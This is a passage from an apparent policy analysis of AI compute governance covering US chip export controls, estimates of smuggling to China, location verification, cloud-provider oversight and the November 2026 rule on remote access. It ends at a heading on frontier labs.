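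The sales chain makes export controls harder to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they knew it meant to divert the chips. BIS's guidance requires sellers to ask questions when they see warning signs and forbids them from deliberately remaining ignorant. Even so, each extra reseller further separates the seller from the final user. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking the paperwork for every chip is infeasible, and they rate document checks as weak because smugglers can forge documents.

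### A policy that keeps changing direction

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for sales to China of chips at the level of the A100 and above | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covers the A800 and H800, and adds some forty countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing, to start in May | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence to sell China the H20 | Tighter |
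| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | H20 sales may resume in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |

The first two rules treated diversion mainly as a problem of particular destinations, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the concern to every country outside a small circle of allies. The United States and eighteen allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, and arms-embargoed countries almost none. Every other country would have had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with larger amounts for approved data-center companies. Smuggling through a third country would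 have used up that country's quota, giving its government a reason to oppose it.

The AI Diffusion Rule let each buyer receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. A network of 100 shell companies could have ordered 170,000 that way if nobody connected them. The rule was never tested in practice, because BIS dropped it two days before companies had to comply, after protests from chip companies and allied governments. It remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure during that time whether the parts that restated older guidance still applied.

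Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the export limits, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By July the government had promised licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control law bars fees for licence applications. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in sales it had just restricted on security grounds.

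China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The Chinese government apparently cared more about keeping up demand for Huawei's chips than about getting the H20. A licence to sell therefore has little effect unless the buyer's government agrees, and relaxing export controls to keep China dependent on American chips may not work.

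In January 2026, within nine months of blocking sales of the H20 to China, the United States adopted a policy of considering sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP. The president set the government's share at 25%, which it planned to collect as an import tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters to show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up the factory capacity needed to fill them. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from third countries and to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company could win a licence for its data center in Shanghai and be refused one for its data center in Malaysia.

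The policy caps shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers, and it appears to count all units shipped so far. American customers had already bought large numbers of H200s by January 2026, so China's allowance could be big even if those customers have since moved on to newer chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its export rules again in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The same rule restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or worse treatment under the export rules. This does part of what the Diffusion Rule's quotas would have done,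 but only after a country has become a known diversion route.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although BIS normally writes such rules itself. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the rule followed within days of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigning amid reports of an affair with the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. American agencies had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so the scandal probably added more political pressure than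 new evidence. Huang has since returned to Nvidia, and the rule remains in force.

Chip controls have been much less durable than the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines. This is partly because loosening a chip rule produces billions of dollars in sales within a quarter, as customers are ready to buy, and partly because BIS can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. If BIS later restores a ban, it cannot recall the chips sold in the meantime.

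A statute would be harder to reverse. The AI OVERWATCH Act is part of the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### How chips get to China

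Smugglers usually begin with a lawful export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), on the usual pattern. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

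In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the allegations, after the real servers had gone to China, the conspirators set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can therefore approve fakes. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and checking the identities of the people showing it.

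Megaspeed went in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report that American agencies noticed suspicious activity in 2024, but Nvidia did not stop selling to the company until June 2025. In the meantime, Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations in February 2025, and American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records that May.

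US officials allege that a network linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive diverted about 240,000 restricted chips worth $7.5 billion to China. Faisal (2026) reports the allegation in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation based on interviews and hundreds of corporate filings. No charges against the former chief executive have been reported. That is about $31,000 a chip, a plausible price for H100s and H200s, which made up most of the chips according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*.

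If the allegation is right, this one network moved chips with about three times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. The chips would be worth more than sixteen times the $450 million that the administration requested for BIS's entire 2027 budget.

### How many chips

Nobody observes smuggling directly, so every total is inferred from the evidence that has come to light. CNAS published the best-known early estimate in June 2025. Its researchers, including Grunewald, used press reports of individual deals, sellers' advertisements and other traces to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. The Financial Times later found $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in three months of 2025. At $31,000 a chip, that is a rate of about 130,000 a year.

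Prosecutions give firmer evidence, because each case has to be documented well enough to survive in court, but they cover only the smugglers who got caught. Procurement records identify some final users, which is rare, but they miss any buyer that does not publish its purchases. Yang (2026) uses these records in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* to show that restricted institutions got hold of the chips.

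The largest estimate, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis in *No Red Flags*, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Most of that gap could have arisen without smuggling. Taiwan records exports by destination, while China records imports by where the goods were made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to Shanghai through a warehouse in Malaysia is an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China can buy freely. The mismatch shows only that a lot of trade takes an indirect route.

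Nanos and colleagues therefore rely on price. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, even with ordinary servers included. An eight-chip AI server costs about that much, and a typical ordinary server costs a small fraction of it. Licensed H200 sales cannot easily explain the shipments, because the January policy covers only exports from the United States. The prices could still have an innocent explanation if some importers declare a whole rack of ordinary equipment as one unit.

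Public figures support only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would need 0.3 gigawatts if they were H100s and about 0.6 if they were Blackwells. The rest of the estimate depends on private sources and on SemiAnalysis's comparison of shipments with known data centers. SemiAnalysis sells that data and promotes it in the article, so it benefits if readers believe public figures miss most of the trade. That is a reason to want the method published, though the firm also has an incentive to be accurate because its customers pay for accuracy.

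| Estimate | Evidence | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case | Criminal charges | about 50,000 | 0.06 GW |
| CNAS, for 2024 | Reported deals and other traces | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | 0.17 GW |
| Network linked to Megaspeed | Officials' allegations | 240,000 | 0.3 GW |
| Nanos and colleagues, public data for 2026 | Trade statistics | about 220,000 | 0.3–0.6 GW |
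| Nanos and colleagues, total | Trade statistics and private data | about 1.25 million | 1.5 GW |

The conversions are rough. They assume that each H100 and its share of the site use 1.2 kilowatts and, where only a dollar value is known, that an eight-chip server costs $400,000. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If Nanos and colleagues are right, smuggling has at least doubled China's stock, and the equipment controls that hold back Huawei have affected the total much less than they appear to. If the true figure for smuggling is closer to CNAS's, it adds a useful but modest amount.

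Satellite images could in principle help settle this, since 1.5 gigawatts would fill four or five sites as big as Horinger, and Epoch AI found only two sites in China likely to match it. But buyers of smuggled chips don't need to put them in one place, and small clusters are hard to spot.

### What a chip register would add

An inspector can't tell that chips are missing from a building without knowing which ones should be there. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies have shipped over time, not what a site holds today. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres in a pre-approval scheme must keep them and report twice a year.

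A register would record each accelerator when it left the factory and require every owner to report selling or moving it. It would be cheap to start, because chips already have serial numbers and very few companies make them. But it would rely on owners' own reports, and a company prepared to put fake labels on dummy servers would also file false reports, so a register needs an independent check.

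Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests highly as a check on smuggling. The regulator picks a few serial numbers and gives the owner a short time to send in those chips. A smuggler would have to get the right ones back from China in time, and putting their serial numbers on other chips with stickers would not help. The sample can be small. If a quarter of a company's chips were missing, a request for ten would include at least one missing chip about 94% of the time.

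### What a signed network delay can prove

Location verification uses the internet to check where a chip is. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals often can't get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake. The leading proposal is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
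2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and measures the time that has passed.
4. It converts the time into a maximum distance:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time / 2) × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light (Semiconductor Engineering, *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*), or roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives 4 milliseconds after a request therefore comes from at most 400 kilometres away.

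Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fibre, and 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is not in China. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby because its owner can only make replies slower.

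A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because an indirect route or a congested network also adds delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow down the chip's likely position, but the result is an estimate, less certain than the distance limit set by the speed of light. A regulator should treat a slow reply as a reason to inspect, not as proof of smuggling.

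The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, a round trip of 1.5 milliseconds in fibre, and ordinary network delays can exceed that. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* works through the case of Japan and China, where the sea puts more distance between the two countries. Near a land border, the landmark has to be close to the chip, and the result may still be unclear.

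The signature is the other weak point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A device in Singapore holding the copied key could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

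Avellar and Grunewald add that the method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse that have not yet been switched on, and many chips disappear in transit. Chips that never go online do not respond either, but a regulator with a register can list the chips that should have responded and did not. The check would still not identify a Chinese customer using the chip remotely from another country.

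Cost is not much of an obstacle. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 extra landmarks would be needed, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary cloud servers as landmarks.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some such check. Senator Tom Cotton's original version gave the government 180 days to put it in place. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). It directs the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips but lets the department choose from options that include location pings and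 periodic audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. The objection is sound, because a company that knows the inspection date can prepare for it, as the Super Micro case suggests.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Still, his account fits Nvidia's December 2025 announcement of Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for monitoring chips across data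 centers that could indicate which country they are in.

The more serious objection is that foreign customers may not want chips that report to the US government. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips contain no "kill switches" and should not. Delay measurement does not need one, since the chip only responds to a query, but this also means it cannot stop a smuggled chip from being used. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that existing schemes only report whether a chip is inside its permitted region and leave the response to others. It proposes adding hardware that can act against a chip in the wrong place, which would make smuggled chips less useful but also give foreign buyers a much stronger reason to choose Huawei.

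In July 2026 senators added the bill to the annual defense bill, together with the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Beijing denounced all three (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them. As of 5 December Congress had not passed the bill.

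The act covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States itself, where a buyer needs no licence and the act would require no check. The five-country licence has the same gap, so a smuggler who buys chips in California has to get past only the controls on goods leaving American ports.

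## Cloud providers: controlling access to rented compute

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without owning it by renting one in another country and sending its work over the internet. Until November 2026, American export law did little to stop this. But rented access is also the easiest kind for a government to withdraw, because a cloud company keeps the machine and can shut a customer out within minutes, while Nvidia has no practical way to recall an accelerator it has sold. BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers let data centers that already held unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*.

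### Four roles for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud companies as intermediaries between regulators and the few customers who rent enough chips to build or run frontier models. These roles are much like what banks do when they check who their customers are, keep records of payments, report suspicious ones and freeze accounts.

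The first role for cloud providers is security. A lab that trains on rented machines also keeps its model weights on them, so its security depends partly on the provider's locks, firmware and network defences. One provider often serves several labs, so a single improvement protects them all. Heim and colleagues judge current practice good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

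Record keeping means logging who rented which machines and when, which providers already do for billing. After an accident, a regulator could use the records to trace who had trained or run the model involved.

Verifying takes more work, because the provider has to check what customers claim. If a developer says it is training several small models, each below a reporting threshold, the provider can compare that claim with the machines' activity and tell the regulator about any mismatch.

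A cloud provider can enforce rules by closing an account, reducing the number of chips a customer can use, stopping a single job, or refusing to start a large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Providers already close accounts routinely. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data to recognise it.

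Enforcement also needs a legal basis, which the United States mostly lacked when Heim and colleagues wrote. The Defense Production Act let the government demand information from American companies but did not set up ongoing checks. An emergency-powers law let it restrict dealings with foreigners while the president kept a national emergency in force. Neither law clearly allowed a regulator to order Microsoft or Amazon to halt an American lab's training run.

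### What a provider can see

| Information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Often |
| Billing | Type of chip, number of machines, hours used | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
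| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | Providers do not normally look |

This list follows Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of others. The billing record is probably the most useful item, because it sets an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have done. For example, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take 13,000 H100s running at full capacity. A provider looking for runs of that size and length can ignore every customer renting fewer chips, without examining anyone's work.

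At a more realistic 34% of peak speed, the same 90-day run would need about 38,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000, which at that speed would overshoot the threshold by more than half. Either way, very few customers qualify. More would qualify under a threshold of 10²⁵, which 1,300 H100s could reach in 90 days at full speed. Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the higher threshold already misses some frontier models.

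A customer can also split a run over time. It could train for a month with each of three providers, copying the partly trained model from one to the next. Copying the weights takes only minutes, so switching adds almost no delay, and each provider sees only a third of the total compute. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the amount. A customer who rents 38,000 H100s for a month is computing at the speed of a frontier run, whatever total that provider has recorded.

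Below the level of metering, the provider is mostly blind. It cannot tell which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a safety test, without reading confidential files. Providers' terms forbid this except to keep the machines running or under legal compulsion. A possible way round is confidential computing, which uses a sealed area built into some processors, including the H100:

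1. The customer loads its code and data into the sealed area, where the provider cannot read them.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of which code it is running.
3. The provider or a regulator checks the signature and learns that one fact, such as that the customer ran an agreed test, and nothing else.

Nobody had fully proven this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote, and one published method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. The sealed area also hinders oversight when the customer doesn't want to prove anything, because it hides the work from a provider that might otherwise have had a lawful reason to look.

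### Telling training from inference

Several proposed rules treat training and inference differently, so researchers have tested whether outsiders can tell them apart. Heim and colleagues cite an early result on a related task, identifying which of ten kinds of neural network was running. A classifier that used only measurements from the machines did this with 95% accuracy in a study of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT.

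Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this distinction on a single Nvidia H200, using a coil that senses the current in a power cable. The measurements therefore did not depend on the chip's own reports, which an operator could fake. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, the method separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. Training seems to be recognizable because the chip updates the model's weights at the end of each step, which never happens during inference.

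Most of the signal in Gargiulo's recordings lay below about 20,000 cycles a second, which is slow enough for electronics that a cheaper instrument might be enough. It is still far too fast for an ordinary electricity meter, so someone would have to install sensors inside the building. The cloud provider could do that easily, but a foreign inspector would need permission to enter.

A classifier that is 97% accurate can still produce mostly false reports if few customers break the rules. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs running and ten are training runs that customers should have reported. The classifier would flag nearly all ten, along with about 30 innocent jobs, so three in four reports to the regulator would be wrong. If the provider first used billing records to narrow the list to 50 jobs, only one or two of the flags would be false. Heim and colleagues raise the same problem with a 5%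 error rate. They add that researchers usually test classifiers on jobs they run themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, while real customers' jobs are more varied.

Customers may also disguise training as other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes this in its data, where 59 of the 93 training programs were disguised as inference or as something other than machine learning. Its classifier learned from more than 100 hours of signals that a provider can collect without slowing the chip. A rival method, WAVE, identifies inference with 87–93% accuracy, but its overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% is more than any paying customer would accept. Gargiulo also recorded 680 attempts to pass training off as inference.

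A chip's own reports are of little use when its operator is a suspect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from that assumption and examines how a chip's response times change when other work is competing for it. Such delays can show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but they give much less information about what work it is doing.

The larger worry is that the distinction between training and inference may fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification works only while the two leave different traces, and that they are converging. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is inference, and only occasionally updates its weights. As labs move more of their compute into this kind of training, providers will find it harder to tell training from inference, though counting chips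 does not depend on the distinction.

### How the remote-access gap opened

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. On this view, an export meant sending someone an item, such as a machine or a copy of a program, so a foreigner who used an American program on an American server without being able to download it had received nothing that BIS controlled. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, sets out the history.

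That position did little harm while the controlled goods were machines that people wanted to own. It left a large gap in export controls in October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the best AI chips to China. A Chinese lab that could not import an H100 to Shanghai could lawfully rent a thousand of them in Malaysia from an operator with no Chinese owner.

The government's first attempt to address this focused on gathering information. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, look into who ultimately owned it, and report any that used their machines to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Providers would have refused service only in narrow cases, such as foreigners with a record of cyberattacks from American servers, so a Chinese lab that identified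 itself truthfully could have kept renting compute.

Critics objected that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and push business to foreign clouds. Heim and colleagues avoid most of these objections by proposing checks only on customers who rent at frontier scale, but they would also check Americans. The duty to report training runs rested on the executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

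Congress has considered a more direct answer, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export control law so that BIS could regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled chip over a network much as it regulates a shipment. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026. Nanos and colleagues still listed the act among legislation on the way on 4 December 2026.

In January 2026, BIS made licences to sell H200-class chips to China conditional on the buyer screening its own customers, so that nobody on an American blacklist or tied to a foreign military could use the chips remotely, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. The requirement covered only chips sold under those licences.

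### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule controls the chips and leaves the status of the rental service largely unchanged. Exporters, and anyone who resells or transfers the chips abroad, now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the 2009 position considerably without quite overturning it.

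"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,840) or 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. It would take five rack-sized servers with 72 B200s each to exceed that threshold.

An operator in Japan might buy 5,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese lab. Those 1,000 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence if it knows of the plan. If the operator rents to a Japanese carmaker first and signs the Chinese lab a year later, the operator needs a licence at that point, because the rule also covers changes of use. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the supplier's licence requirement because, according to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

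Operators cannot get under the limit just by spreading a tenant over several of their own buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as one system. BIS decides licence applications case by case, so approval is possible. The exemption for commercial recommender systems matters most for a company such as ByteDance, the Chinese creator of TikTok, which also runs language models. Billing records cannot show whether a rented chip is running a recommender system or a language model.

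Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

A Chinese lab can still do useful work under the limit. The 2.8 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 would have taken about five months on 760 chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same chips, at 30% of peak speed, would take about 14 years. The rule as written therefore mainly restricts the largest training runs and serving a model to millions of people, and has little effect on a lab that trains a small model and can wait.

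### Ways round it

The most obvious way around the rule is a shell company. The rule requires data centers to look into direct and indirect ownership, and it covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so renting through a front is a violation if the operator knows about it. But finding out who is behind a customer is hard. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm writing about the separate Affiliates Rule, reports that no commercial screening tool adds up ownership across the different American blacklists, and that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid collecting the data. Providers can see where and when customers log in, but customers can route their traffic through another country, and login hours can't distinguish users in Malaysia or Singapore from users in Beijing, which is in the same time zone.

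A shell company also need not have a Chinese owner. If friends or former employees own it, a search for its ultimate parent won't reveal who is behind it. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers follow the example of banks, which sometimes commission an intelligence report on a high-risk client. These reports are expensive, but customers wanting thousands of accelerators are rare and valuable enough that a provider can afford to commission them.

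Splitting an order among unrelated providers is easier, and staying under the threshold this way may not even require lying. Ten operators that each rent out 750 H100s are all under the limit, and together they supply 7,500. If the tenant runs one training job across all ten, the sites are arguably linked, but none of the operators would be able to tell. Slow connections between sites would hold back training but not inference, because each cluster can run its own copies of the model. A limit on the rate of computing therefore gives customers a reason to split their work among providers at the same time, just as a limit on total operations gives them a reason to split it over time. The remedy in both cases is for providers to compare records, which Heim and colleagues suggest doing in a form that protects customers' privacy. The November rule does not include such an exchange.

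The rule also omits data centers inside the United States, which is stranger because Washington has more direct authority over them than over any in Malaysia. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover a sale from Nvidia to a data center in Texas. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data center in the United States and use it from China. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have given the government information about foreign customers of American clouds, but it would not have stopped them from renting. The current rule can stop rentals everywhere except in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself.

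Cloud providers cannot deny compute to a company that runs its own cluster. This includes Chinese companies using Huawei chips at home or smuggled Nvidia chips, and only controls on the chips themselves can affect them. Heim and colleagues want any oversight scheme to treat a company's internal use of compute like a customer's, so that companies with their own data centers are not exempt. That helps with Meta or Google, but not with a company whose own government would not enforce the scheme.

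Leverage over foreign providers is harder to judge. The rule applies to the chips wherever they are, so it binds a Malaysian or Emirati operator that uses Nvidia hardware, and BIS can punish violations by refusing the operator more chips. That threat is strong against a company that is still expanding, weak against one that already has all the chips it wants, at least until they wear out, and ineffective against one that runs on Huawei chips.

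Heim and colleagues worried in 2024 that rules in one country would drive high-risk customers to another with looser rules. They also worried that foreigners would distrust American clouds that report to Washington, which in 2022 had used its surveillance law to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. For allies, they propose that a provider report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some of the information. For other countries, they discuss a "club" that supplies advanced chips only to countries with similar oversight. BIS's threat to penalize countries that tolerate evasion roughly resembles the club, but doesn't offer the benefits of membership.

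### First effects and legal objections

Companies reacted before the first deadline. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues relayed a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Customers there have reportedly learned that Dell and Super Micro cannot deliver servers they had ordered. Some data-center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects.

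These accounts are second-hand and reflect two different controls. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia is probably the main reason shipments stopped. The frozen loans and attempted sales are better evidence about controls on remote access, because they involve operators whose business depended on Chinese tenants. The banks' caution may matter most, because operators need to borrow to buy the chips. An operator might take the risk that BIS will trace its tenant, but a lender gains nothing from that risk. A drawback is that forced sales put restricted chips on the second-hand market, and the sellers have a strong reason not to question buyers closely.

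The legal footing is less secure. For years, companies could rely on BIS opinions that renting out computing power was not an export. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed. Operators that followed the old opinions, and their lenders, will want to know whether the government now thinks those operators broke the law.

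A challenger might also argue that BIS has power over goods, not services, and that Congress would hardly be debating a Remote Access Security Act if the agency already had the authority. BIS would probably answer that it is licensing a chip's use, as it has long done for other goods, and it calls the control "a logical extension" of existing ones. That seems a fair description of the licence for new shipments. It fits less well for chips that an operator bought lawfully years ago and now rents to someone new, since only data moves. An act of Congress would settle the point, and would be harder than a BIS rule for the next administration to drop.

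Morrison Foerster expects industry comments to focus on the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest, as good lawyers would under any threshold. If enough operators follow the advice, BIS will find many tenants just under 12 million, as it found chips just under its earlier limits.

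### When the provider has a stake in the lab

The gatekeeper model assumes that a provider can refuse a customer without much harm to its own business. That is roughly true of an independent operator with Chinese tenants, but mostly not of the companies that supply the leading American labs. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI belong to companies that run their own data centers, and Epoch AI estimates that these three labs used about 52% of the five leading labs' compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, much of it from companies that have invested in them.

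When one company is both provider and lab, the provider's report is the lab reporting on itself. The report is still useful because an inspector can ask for electricity bills and chip purchase records, and a false report would have to match them. When the provider is only an investor in the lab, its conflict of interest discourages it from both cutting the lab off and reporting an undeclared training run. Heim and colleagues think such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

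A provider that depends on a lab's business can be reluctant to enforce rules against the lab even if it owns no shares in it. An order the size of OpenAI's with Microsoft would make any supplier hesitate, and a smaller company that borrowed to build for one tenant could go bankrupt by enforcing a rule against that tenant. The risk is smaller during a shortage like that of 2026, when a provider that cuts off a lab can soon rent the chips to another customer, than in a glut, when it would struggle to rent them out.

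The paper's remedies are spot checks by government, protection for whistleblowers, licences for the providers themselves, and limits on the closest partnerships, including through competition law. Whistleblower protection looks the most promising, because many engineers at two companies would have to stay silent to hide a large run from a regulator. Licensing is more doubtful, because a government is unlikely to shut down Microsoft's cloud over a false report when hospitals and its own ministries run on it. Heim and colleagues also suggest making a provider's supply of new AI chips depend on its good conduct, a penalty that a government could bring itself to impose.

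## Frontier labs: controlling models and their developers

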